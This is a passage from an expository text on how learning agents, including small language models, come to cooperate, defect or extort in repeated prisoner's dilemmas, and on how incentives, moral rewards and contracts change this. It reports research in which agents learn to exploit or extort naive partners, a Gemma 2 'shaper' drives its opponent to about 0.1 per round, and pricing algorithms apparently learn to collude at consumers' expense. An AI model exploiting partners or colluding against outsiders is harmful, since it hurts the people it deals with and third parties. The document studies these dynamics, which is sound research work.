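Gauthier's egoist decides what to do by reasoning about the game, but a learning agent need not know that it is playing one. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and receives a number, its reward, after each one. It then adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that those that brought higher rewards become more likely. If the reward is the agent's own payoff, the agent is self-interested in a very narrow sense, and researchers can observe whether it learns to cooperate.

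### Why independent learners end up defecting

Suppose Row cooperates with probability *x* in a single prisoner's dilemma, and Column with probability *y*. With the standard payoffs, Row's expected reward is 1 − *x* + 2*y*. Row controls only *x*, and defecting always gives it 1 more than cooperating, so every adjustment Row makes to increase its reward lowers *x*. Column lowers *y* for the same reason. If both start by cooperating 90% of the time, each has an expected reward of 1.9. Their adjustments reduce this step by step until both always defect and each gets 1.

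An agent that learns this way is called an *independent* or *naive* learner, because it treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Repeating the game can make cooperation profitable for such a learner, but only if its partner reciprocates. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on the repeated dilemma in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An untrained agent has random probabilities, so on average it doesn't punish defection or reward cooperation. Its partner therefore gains 1 by defecting and loses nothing later. Once both have learned to defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0.

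In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged a payoff of 1.02 per round. (Foerster and colleagues used payoffs that were all 3 lower than the standard ones used here, which doesn't change the game, so the figures are converted.) The agents valued each round at 96% of the one before it, which works like a 96% chance of another round. That is far above the threshold of 1/2 for grim or tit-for-tat, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, but the learners didn't find it.

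### Taking the other agent's learning into account

A naive learner ignores that its partner will learn from what happens. Foerster and colleagues designed a method, LOLA, that takes this into account. Let V(*r*, *c*) be Row's expected total reward when Row has policy *r* and Column has policy *c*. A naive Row changes *r* to raise V(*r*, *c*). A LOLA agent first predicts the step Δ*c* by which Column will improve its own policy, then changes *r* to raise V(*r*, *c* + Δ*c*). The prediction matters because Δ*c* depends on *r*. If Row reciprocates, Column's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits Row. So reciprocating can raise V(*r*, *c* + Δ*c*) even when it lowers V(*r*, *c*).

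Two LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round, and Foerster and colleagues put the probability that they played tit-for-tat at 81%, against about 21% for naive learners. In a separate test they also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. Row's average reward comes first in each cell:

| | Column is naive | Column uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **Row uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

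One can read this table as a choice between two dispositions, as in Gauthier's theory. A lone constrained maximizer among straightforward ones gained nothing in that theory, but a lone LOLA agent does gain, because it changes what the other agent learns and so doesn't have to find a partner who is already cooperative. When the only alternative is naive learning, LOLA is the better choice whatever the other agent uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that looks one step further ahead by assuming its partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it earned 1.83, less than the 1.96 that LOLA would have earned.

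One weakness of the method is that it requires the other agent's exact policy, much as FairBot requires the other program's code. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens without this knowledge in a game where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes the other agent lose 2 points. Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's policies, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them from behaviour.

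LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. It is therefore puzzling that two such agents cooperate at all, and the explanation later researchers found involves extortion.

### How to extort a learner

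Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that a player of the repeated dilemma can force an unequal division on her opponent without knowing anything about his strategy. She only has to remember the previous round. Suppose Row uses these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that Row now cooperates |
|---|---|
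| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Row cooperated, Column defected | 0.3 |
| Row defected, Column cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Column always cooperates, only the first and third lines apply. Let *s* be the long-run share of rounds in which Row cooperates. Then *s* = 0.8*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*), so *s* is 5/7. Row gets 2 in five rounds out of seven and 3 in the other two, an average of 16/7, about 2.29. Column gets 2 in five rounds and 0 in two, an average of 10/7, about 1.43. Both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but Row gains 9/7 and Column only 3/7.

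Row's average gain over mutual defection is three times Column's, whatever Column does. Let *a* be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which Column exploits Row, and *c* the share in which Row exploits Column. In a long game, Row must stop cooperating about as often as she starts again. She stops after 20% of the rounds in which both cooperated and 70% of the rounds in which Column exploited her, and she starts again after 50% of the rounds in which she exploited him. So 0.2*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.5*c*. Row gains *a* − *b* + 2*c* per round on average, and Column gains *a* + 2*b* − *c*. Subtracting three times Column's gain from Row's leaves 5*c* − 2*a* − 7*b*, which is zero by the equation above.

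Suppose Column is a naive learner who cooperates with the same probability *y* in every round. Against Row's strategy, his average reward is 1 + 3*y*/7, which rises with *y*. He therefore drifts towards full cooperation, whereas in the single game he drifted towards defection. Row's average reward, 1 + 9*y*/7, rises three times as fast. Press and Dyson conclude that an opponent who merely evolves towards higher payoffs does best to give in to the extortion.

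If Column is willing to wait, he can instead play tit-for-tat, which always ends up with about the same average payoff as its opponent in a long game. Column's gain must then equal Row's and also be a third of it, so both gains are zero and both players average 1. Column gets 3/7 less per round by holding out than by giving in, but Row gets 9/7 less, and she could get 2 by cooperating with him. If Row is also learning, she may therefore be the one who gives way. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies, which refuse to give in, can foster fairness and cooperation for this reason.

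People sometimes give in to extortion. In the experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. This knowledge may matter because there is no point in being angry at a machine or trying to teach a lesson to a program that can't learn.

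### How mutual extortion turns into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses extortion to explain why agents like LOLA cooperate. Its *learning-aware* agents play a long series of games against the same partner and maximize their total reward over the series. If the partner is a naive learner, it updates its policy between games, so a learning-aware agent can find out how its own actions affect what the partner learns.

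They identify three steps. First, a learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it begins by always defecting. Second, two agents that have learned to extort become cooperative when they meet. Two copies of the extortion strategy above would each have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so each scores 1. Either would do better by giving in, so each one's policy pushes the other towards cooperation, as it would a naive learner.

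The third step is that learning-aware agents acquire the ability to extort by training alongside naive ones. When Meulemans and colleagues trained groups containing both kinds, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another. In groups with only learning-aware agents, all the agents defected. Learning-aware agents don't update their policies during a series, so in these groups none of them sees a partner learn or discovers that reciprocating can teach a partner to cooperate.

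This account also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's actual policy. After a few simulated learning steps, this learner still resembles the partner, which is another extortioner, but after many steps the resemblance disappears and only the incentive to extort is left. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both ended with low rewards. A naive learner that they trained against an agent looking 20 steps ahead gave in to unfair terms.

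Those results come from calculations that use the agents' exact expected rewards. In practice an agent learns from samples, and its partner usually learns from many games at once. One defection then barely affects the partner's next update, but that update changes how the partner plays in all the games. Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule that adds up these small effects. Agents that used it cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind they were facing. Under two earlier rules that weighed the effects wrongly, the whole group defected. The successful agents kept naive learners cooperating at the beginning of a series and exploited them towards the end, when there was little future learning left to influence. This resembles the problem of the known last round.

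The same rule worked in a somewhat more complex game. Two agents pick apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time, so each agent does better if the other cleans. Each can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents zapped each other less than agents trained by the earlier rules did, and divided the cleaning more evenly. They left more of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than naive agents paired with agents trained by the earlier rules.

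### Learning within a single game

These experiments use two kinds of agent, and researchers have to build both. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one kind can be enough. They used *in-context learning*, in which a neural network adapts to what it has seen so far in a game without changing its stored weights. Such a network can behave like a naive learner within a game, while training slowly changes its weights between games.

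To produce this ability, Weis and colleagues trained each agent in a mixed pool. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each made up of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Every game lasted 100 rounds. The agent had to work out whom it was facing from the other player's moves alone. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods with ten random starting points, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both.

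Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the set-up at a time. When the agents trained only against other learners, they ended up defecting, because they had no reason to become good at adapting to different opponents. They also defected when told at the start of each game which fixed strategy they were facing, or that they were facing another learner. In the results about readable code, knowing more about the other player made cooperation possible because the code showed how that player would respond, which the label "learner" doesn't. The label only removes the need to identify the opponent during the game, and an agent that doesn't adjust to its opponent during the game can't be taught to cooperate during it.

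Weis and colleagues also tested the suggested mechanism in stages. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies until it could adapt to them, then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 1.9 per round with one training method and 2.25 with the other, on the standard payoffs. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation, but with the second method some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point.

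The agents also cooperated selectively. Part-way through training, they often defected against fixed strategies they had identified as unlike tit-for-tat. In Danielson's terms, they were closer to reciprocal cooperators than to conditional ones. Their training rewarded them for exploiting anyone who wouldn't respond, with no penalty for doing so.

All the games also had the same length, so backward induction applies. But Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, much like the program that cannot count to 100. More capable networks might not behave this way.

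### A language model that exploited its opponent

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result may carry over to large language models, which also learn in context and train on very varied data. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi had earlier trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to play the repeated dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 (*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025). When both copies were naive learners, however, they ended up defecting and earned 1 each.

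The researchers then turned one copy into a "shaper". It updated its weights only after five games of 20 rounds, while its opponent updated after every game. It also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could indirectly observe the opponent's learning. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper did about as well against opponents that started out more or less cooperative.

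Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense can't explain such a lopsided result. An extortioner must leave its victim at least the payoff from mutual defection, which here limits its own average to about 3.67. The opponent here got far less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually. A learner that kept trying defection would presumably notice the loss eventually, so the exploitation may last only as long as the opponent is slow to learn.

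The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired a shaper with a naive learner, which should lead to exploitation according to the first step of the three-step account. Cooperation should appear when both sides can shape each other. In their experiments on the dilemma, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate on equal terms only after the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it a higher reward than any other outcome.

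Shaping did help both sides in a *stag hunt*, where two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer but has a lower payoff. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stag and got about 3.96 each. The stag hunt is an assurance game, so the shaper had no motive to exploit its opponent once they had settled on stag. Depending on the payoffs, shaping can therefore move a pair out of a bad equilibrium or keep one of them in a worse outcome.

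All these shaping experiments had two players. With a hundred players, one agent's behavior would usually have little effect on what any other agent learned, and an agent that defected to punish one free rider would also hurt everyone else, as in the groups that cannot shut anyone out. The games were also small. Garcia Segura and colleagues' model replied with a single token, the unit of text that language models produce, so it couldn't promise, threaten or explain itself. In every game, the researchers fixed the payoffs and supplied them as rewards. An agent negotiating for a real client would often have to guess what the other side wants, and could mistake a bad outcome for a betrayal.

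### When learned cooperation harms outsiders

Some independent learners do cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that two agents that begin by always defecting can learn *Pavlov*, a strategy in which a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The agents learn by *Q-learning*, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Here, the situation is the outcome of the previous round.

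The proof requires optimistic starting estimates. While both agents defect, they learn how little mutual defection pays and lower their estimate for defecting. Their estimate for cooperating stays high because they haven't tried it yet, so they eventually switch. For a while they alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. This lowers their estimate of what defecting after mutual cooperation pays, until they prefer to keep cooperating.

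The proof also assumes that both agents use the same table, so they act alike except for occasional random moves. They learn that mutual cooperation, with a reward of 2, is better than mutual defection, with a reward of 1. They seldom defect against a cooperator and get the reward of 3 that makes defection tempting. In this respect they are more like two copies of CliqueBot than two strangers. Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations by other researchers in which agents with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but their own theorem doesn't cover that case.

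It also doesn't cover the standard payoffs. Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round, so a player who defects against it gets 3 and then 1, instead of 2 and 2. She gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, which always counts for a little less, so she should defect. In general, cooperating is better only if the weight on the next round is greater than (T − R)/(R − P), which is exactly 1 here. If mutual cooperation gave 2.5 instead of 2, any weight above 1/3 would be enough.

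Economists usually call this kind of cooperation collusion. For two competing shops, keeping prices high is cooperating and undercutting the other is defecting. Bertrand and colleagues report that by 2015 a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers were using pricing algorithms. They cite simulations by their co-author Emilio Calvano and others, in which Q-learning programs kept prices high by rewarding and punishing one another. They also cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others. Pricing algorithms that learn began spreading there in 2017, and stations that adopted them earned higher margins only if their competitors had adopted them too. That is what one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to compete. The evidence comes from a real market, but it is indirect, because margins don't show what strategy the programs had learned.

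Similarly, if the prisoners in the original story are guilty, everyone else may hope that they fail to cooperate. Whether a rule or reward that makes agents cooperate is good therefore depends on whose payoffs it counts. Motorists pay higher prices when the sellers cooperate, but a pricing program that learns only from its owner's profits does not take the motorists' loss into account.

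## Changing the rewards of learning agents

The simplest way for a designer to make independent learners cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is to fine them for defecting, as Hobbes's sovereign would. If Row cooperates with probability *x* and Column with probability *y*, a fine of *f* changes Row's expected reward to

1 − *x* + 2*y* − *f*(1 − *x*).

This rises with *x* whenever *f* is above 1, so the same learning process that led Row to defect now leads it to cooperate. A subsidy of more than 1 for each act of cooperation has the same effect.

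### Who pays and who observes

Fines cost nothing once both agents cooperate, but the designer must keep paying subsidies to both agents every round. The subsidies total more than 2 per round, while moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the agents' total payoff by only 2. The gains from cooperation therefore can't cover the subsidies.

A fine works only if the designer has good information about defections and rewards. If the designer notices a defection with probability *d*, the expected fine is *df*, which has to be more than the 1 an agent gains by defecting. A fine of 1.5 stops working if the designer misses more than a third of defections. It also stops working if all the rewards double, because an agent then gains 2 by defecting.

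The designer must also be able to recognize defection. In a *sequential social dilemma*, agents act over many steps, and cooperation is a property of their whole policy. In Harvest, for example, agents get 1 point for each apple they pick and can fire a beam that freezes another agent for 25 steps. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and none grow back once all are gone. Picking an apple does little harm when many are left but is disastrous when it is the last one, so a fine on picking apples would also punish picking that does little harm.

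Researchers show that such a game is a dilemma by comparing the payoffs of whole policies. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a two-agent version of Harvest. Cooperators never froze each other and sometimes waited for apples to grow, while defectors froze the other agent and picked everything. Average rewards were about 0.9 for exploiting a cooperator, 0.3 for mutual cooperation, 0.06 for mutual defection and −0.01 for being exploited. These payoffs are in the same order as in the standard table, but an exploiter and its victim earn more in total (0.89) than two cooperators (0.6), so a designer who cared only about the total would encourage exploitation.

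### A designer who learns the incentives

A designer who can't work out the right incentives in advance may be able to learn them. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had a central agent distribute rewards in two-player games to improve the players' collective performance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, doubt that training agents centrally on a common reward would suit large populations, and point out that self-interested parties may not accept it.

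More recent work uses central design to help a group recover from disruption. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) studied two agents that share a tree with 16 apples. They recorded 500 games in which the agents moved at random, and they removed some of the apples halfway through each game. They scored each game by comparing it with an undisturbed one on four measures: how much each agent ate, how many apples were left, how equally the agents shared the apples, and how long agents went without eating. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a bad result on one measure lowers it sharply.

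Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then found a reward function that gives a higher total to games with higher scores. They trained new agents on a hybrid of this shared function and a reward for the apples each agent ate. They also took consumption into account when choosing a version of the learned function, because some versions produced agents that scored well by preserving apples and eating very little.

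In tests, the agents faced three disruptions: a loss of apples, slower growth, and one agent moving at random for a period. They ate the last apple in only 13.2% of games, and they ate more than agents trained only on their own consumption. In a larger world with four agents and three trees, the hybrid group ate the last apple in 6 of 50 games, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained only on their own consumption.

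These are large improvements in survival, but the evidence for better recovery is weaker. In the small world, the hybrid agents' resilience score was not significantly better than that of QMIX, an established method for training groups of agents. In the large world, it was not significantly better than that of agents trained on their own consumption. The best reward function also relied on features the researchers had chosen by hand, such as each agent's distance to the nearest apple. Scoring the games required full knowledge of the world and of when the disruption began, which a designer outside a simulation would often lack.

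### Agents that reward one another

Agents can also provide the incentives themselves. Yang and colleagues designed a method called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), in which each agent learns both how to act and how much to reward the other agents for their actions.

Suppose Row gives Column a reward of *g* for cooperating and *h* for defecting. Cooperating costs Column 1 in the game, so Column's next learning step changes its probability of cooperating by

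Δ*y* = *a*(*g* − *h* − 1),

where *a* is its learning rate. After this step, Row's payoff from the game is

1 − *x* + 2(*y* + Δ*y*).

Raising *g* by 1 raises Δ*y* by *a*, and so raises Row's payoff by 2*a*. Raising *h* by 1 lowers it by the same amount. If Row adjusts its incentives at a rate *b*, each update is therefore

*g* → *g* + 2*ab* and *h* → *h* − 2*ab*.

The gap between *g* and *h* grows, and once it exceeds 1, Column starts learning to cooperate. Unlike a LOLA agent, which influences its partner only through its own moves, a LIO agent can use rewards, and it updates them after the partner has actually learned from them.

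In experiments on the repeated dilemma, two LIO agents each earned close to 2 per round on the standard payoffs. When a LIO agent met a naive learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. The experiments did not deduct rewards from the giver's payoff. If they did, Row, as the LIO agent, would give up slightly more than 1 of its 3, leaving it with just under 2 and Column with just over 1. Both would still do better than under mutual defection, so this would be closer to a trade than to ordinary exploitation.

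A simpler approach is *gifting*, which adds "give a reward" to an ordinary learner's list of actions. However, the giver loses reward immediately, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after many games. Yang and colleagues show this in a game where one agent has to pull a lever, which reduces its reward by 1, before the other can leave through a door and receive 10. Ordinary learners never solved this game. Learners that could give gifts sometimes solved it, but LIO agents consistently came close to the best possible total of 9.

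LIO agents also did well in Cleanup, another game with apples and a dirty river. One agent specialized in cleaning, and the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. But Yang and colleagues counted only one ten-thousandth of each reward as a loss to the giver, so the collector lost almost nothing by rewarding the cleaner. They report that the method is sensitive to this fraction. If it is too high, agents stop giving rewards before they can learn what those rewards achieve.

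*D3C* (2020), which describes a rival method, criticizes LIO for requiring access to every other agent's policy, incentives and results. It also reports that ordinary learners reached the maximum total reward in the restricted version of Cleanup that Yang and colleagues used, so LIO's success there may show little. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of LIO that estimates the other agents' policies from their behaviour. That version solved the lever game more slowly and still needed to know what the other agents observed and earned.

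### Free-riding on incentives

With two agents, the one that rewards the other for cooperating also gets the benefit, but in a larger group others share it. Suppose ten agents would each gain 0.5 if somebody cleaned the river, and the cleaner will do it for a reward of 1. The group would gain 5, but any agent that gave the whole reward would lose 0.5 overall. Each would do better if another agent gave it.

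This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. It also applies to punishment, as in Binmore's example of Eve and Adam. According to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), cooperation can break down if every agent leaves the punishing to others. In the model of *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), agents that contribute to a common fund but don't punish always earn more than those that do both. The model also includes agents that punish non-punishers, which removes this advantage. The paper also proposes making agents behave more alike as a remedy, presumably because similar agents can't leave the punishing to one another.

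Rewards and punishments also affect total welfare differently. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models agents that give up some of their own payoff to raise or lower another player's. If an agent gives up 0.5 to change the other player's payoff by 1.5, a reward adds 1 to the total, while a punishment removes 2 because both players lose. However, punishers give up nothing once nobody defects, whereas rewarders have to keep giving up payoff for as long as others cooperate.

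### Incentives that adapt when rewards change

A fixed incentive that is large enough at the start of training can become too small later. Sensors wear out, prices move and designers revise their specifications, and these changes may alter the size of the payoffs even if the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

The method that Altmann and colleagues propose, DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' rewards. It works as follows:

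1. An agent whose latest result is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward for the current training period and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If there are several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference.

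Suppose Row keeps exploiting Column. Row reports a reward of 3, Column's average is 0, and the difference is −3. Row's reward becomes 0 and Column's becomes 3. Rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection don't change, so the game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant. If all the original rewards double, so do the differences, and cooperation remains dominant. An earlier method called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, doesn't adapt like this. With the standard payoffs, a token worth 1 is just enough to offset what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector. If those payoffs double, the agent gets 1 by cooperating, including the token, but could get 2 by defecting too.

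The result for DRIVE assumes that Row keeps exploiting Column. If Column has been averaging 2 and Row defects just once, the difference is −1, and Row ends up with 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. The method therefore penalizes repeated exploitation much more than a single defection.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE on the repeated dilemma, the coin game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve, running each experiment 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the coin games and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards during training according to four schedules. The first multiplied them by up to five, the second shrank them to about 2% of their original size, the third raised them in steps, and the fourth made them rise and fall irregularly. DRIVE's cooperation hardly changed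 under the first three. Under the fourth, it dipped when the rewards almost vanished but soon recovered. MATE became less cooperative in nearly every case and sometimes did worse than naive learners. LIO continued to do well in the four-agent coin game but got worse in the other games.

DRIVE is therefore robust to changing rewards, but not to dishonesty. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a defector that doesn't report its reward to its only neighbour keeps its reward of 3, while the neighbour gets 0. They argue that such an agent also loses the benefits of the exchange. But with two players and the standard payoffs, an agent that could choose whether to report would do best to defect and not report. False responses can also cancel a deserved penalty or impose an undeserved one. So DRIVE needs either a designer who builds reporting into every agent or an enforceable agreement to report.

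### Rewards inside the agent

A designer can also change what an agent values about an outcome, without any payment between agents. This resembles MacIntosh's proposal that Row should acquire new preferences, except that here the designer chooses them.

One example is *inequity aversion*, which lowers an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does. On the standard payoffs, exploiting a cooperator is then worth 3 − 3β, where β measures the agent's dislike of being ahead, so the agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β is above 1/3. This threshold doesn't change if all the rewards double or rise by the same amount. The agent still defects against a defector, because being exploited is worth −3α, where α measures its dislike of being behind.

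Altmann and colleagues found that inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But they used α = 5 and β = 0.05, taken from earlier work. With this β, exploiting a cooperator is still worth 2.85, so defection remains dominant. The experiment shows that the parameter values matter, and gives little reason to think inequity aversion would fail with a higher β.

Other internal rewards come from moral philosophy. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, present them as a compromise between two common approaches. Fixed moral rules are easy to inspect, but can conflict or fail to cover a new situation. Systems that learn morality from human behaviour or feedback are more flexible, but may learn something their designers didn't intend. With a moral reward, the designer states a principle and the agent learns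 how to act on it.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied this idea to Gemma 2, the small language model that Garcia Segura and colleagues also used. The model played the repeated dilemma, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights according to a moral reward. They tried two principles:

- The *utilitarian* reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. On the standard payoffs this is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if one player exploits the other, and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperation is dominant, even against someone who always defects.
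- The *deontological* reward, based on duty, penalizes the model for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round. It doesn't penalize defection against a defector.

Tennant and colleagues report that moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) reasonably objects that those games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general principle. A model could do well in several two-choice games without recognizing a moral problem outside them.

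Another approach gives the model examples to copy. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best choices for a self-interested player and for a moral one, called *homo moralis*, in a dilemma where one player moves first. It then trains GPT-4o to make the same choices.

*Homo moralis* gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) discusses agents that consider only this. In the standard game, such an agent gets 2 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so it cooperates. If an agent gives this consideration weight *k* and its actual payoff weight 1 − *k*, it gains *k* and loses 1 − *k* by cooperating. It therefore cooperates if *k* is above 1/2, whatever it expects the other player to do.

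### When the payment stops or the partner exploits

If a designer abolishes a fine while an agent is still learning, the agent again earns more reward by cooperating less, and it gradually returns to defecting. An internal reward doesn't depend on anyone continuing to enforce it. But an agent trained with a fine also keeps cooperating if the designer stops its learning before abolishing the fine, unless it can observe whether the fine applies. The learning process receives only one number, whether that number represents a fine or a moral principle. An internal reward outlasts a fine only if nobody retrains the agent on something else.

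Retraining may be easy, since Gemma 2 learned to defect in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments and unlearned a selfish strategy when trained with moral rewards. In their overview, Tennant and colleagues mention a suggestion that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unchanged model, which would make its effects easy to reverse.

Internal rewards also differ in how well they protect an agent from exploiters. The table shows the choice that brings the highest immediate reward on the standard payoffs, and what the agent then earns in the game against someone who always defects:

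| What the agent maximizes | With a cooperator | With a defector | Payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own payoff** | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| **Its payoff, less a fine above 1 for defecting** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 |
| **Its payoff with inequity aversion (β above 1/3)** | Cooperates | Defects | 1 |
| **Its payoff, less a penalty above 1 for defecting against a cooperator** | Cooperates | Defects | 1 |
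| **The sum of both payoffs** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 |
| **What it would get if everyone acted alike** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 |

A general fine gives an exploiter a reason to stop because it applies to the exploiter too. A utilitarian agent has no such protection when it meets an agent whose designer didn't install the same reward. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies of language models, ethical constraints could encourage cooperation but might also make the models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

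A utilitarian agent also can't teach a naive learner to cooperate, because it doesn't reciprocate.

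## Contracts, side payments and mediators

Fines and internal rewards depend on a designer who decides how to change the agents' rewards. Agents can also make the change themselves by signing a *contract*, an enforceable agreement to transfer payoff between them depending on what they do. Suppose Row and Column agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out, so the game becomes:

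| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant, because it brings 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Any payment above 1 would achieve this, as would any fine above 1. But a fine leaves a lone cooperator with 0, while the contract compensates him, so he can safely cooperate with someone he doesn't trust.

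*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this contract to introduce a general scheme in which one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. After signing, everyone may still choose any action. Row and Column each get 1 without the contract and 2 with it, so two straightforward maximizers will sign it and then cooperate.

Payments also make possible some agreements that some parties would otherwise reject. In one of the games that Christoffersen and colleagues study, an ambulance is stuck behind cars approaching a merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. No car gains by letting the ambulance through, so the drivers would not agree to give way without payment. But if giving way delays a car by one step and saves the ambulance one step, any payment between 1 and 100 from the ambulance to the car leaves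 both better off.

### Why the players sign an efficient contract

The main theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues uses *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it excludes empty threats. Each player's strategy must be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Suppose Column announces that he will reject any contract worth less than 1.9 to him. If Row believes him, she offers 1.9, and neither gains by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not subgame-perfect, because if she offered 1.5, he would do better to accept than to reject and be left with 1.

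The theorem covers any game in which the agents fully observe what is going on. If a single agent proposes and it can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. Unlike the folk theorem, this result leaves no inefficient equilibria. The proof is easy to follow in the standard game, with Row as the proposer:

1. The highest total is 4. Column gets 1 if there is no contract, so he rejects anything worth less than that. Row can therefore get at most 3.
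2. Row can reach this limit. She proposes that Column pay her 1 on signing, and that anyone who then defects pay a very large penalty. Both cooperate, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 1.
3. A contract that leads to a lower total can't give Row 3, because it would leave Column with less than 1.
4. Column is indifferent between accepting Row's contract and rejecting it. Suppose he would reject it. Row could then ask for 0.99 instead of 1, and he would accept. But asking for 0.999 would be better still, and so on, so Row would have no best offer. A pair of strategies in which Row has no best offer isn't an equilibrium, so in every equilibrium Column accepts.

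The efficient outcome is very uneven: Row gets as much as she would by exploiting Column, and Column gets no more than he would from mutual defection. Letting the agents take turns proposing doesn't reliably fix this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the equilibria can then be inefficient, because an agent may use its turn to improve what it would get if it rejected the other's later offer.

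### Training agents to use contracts

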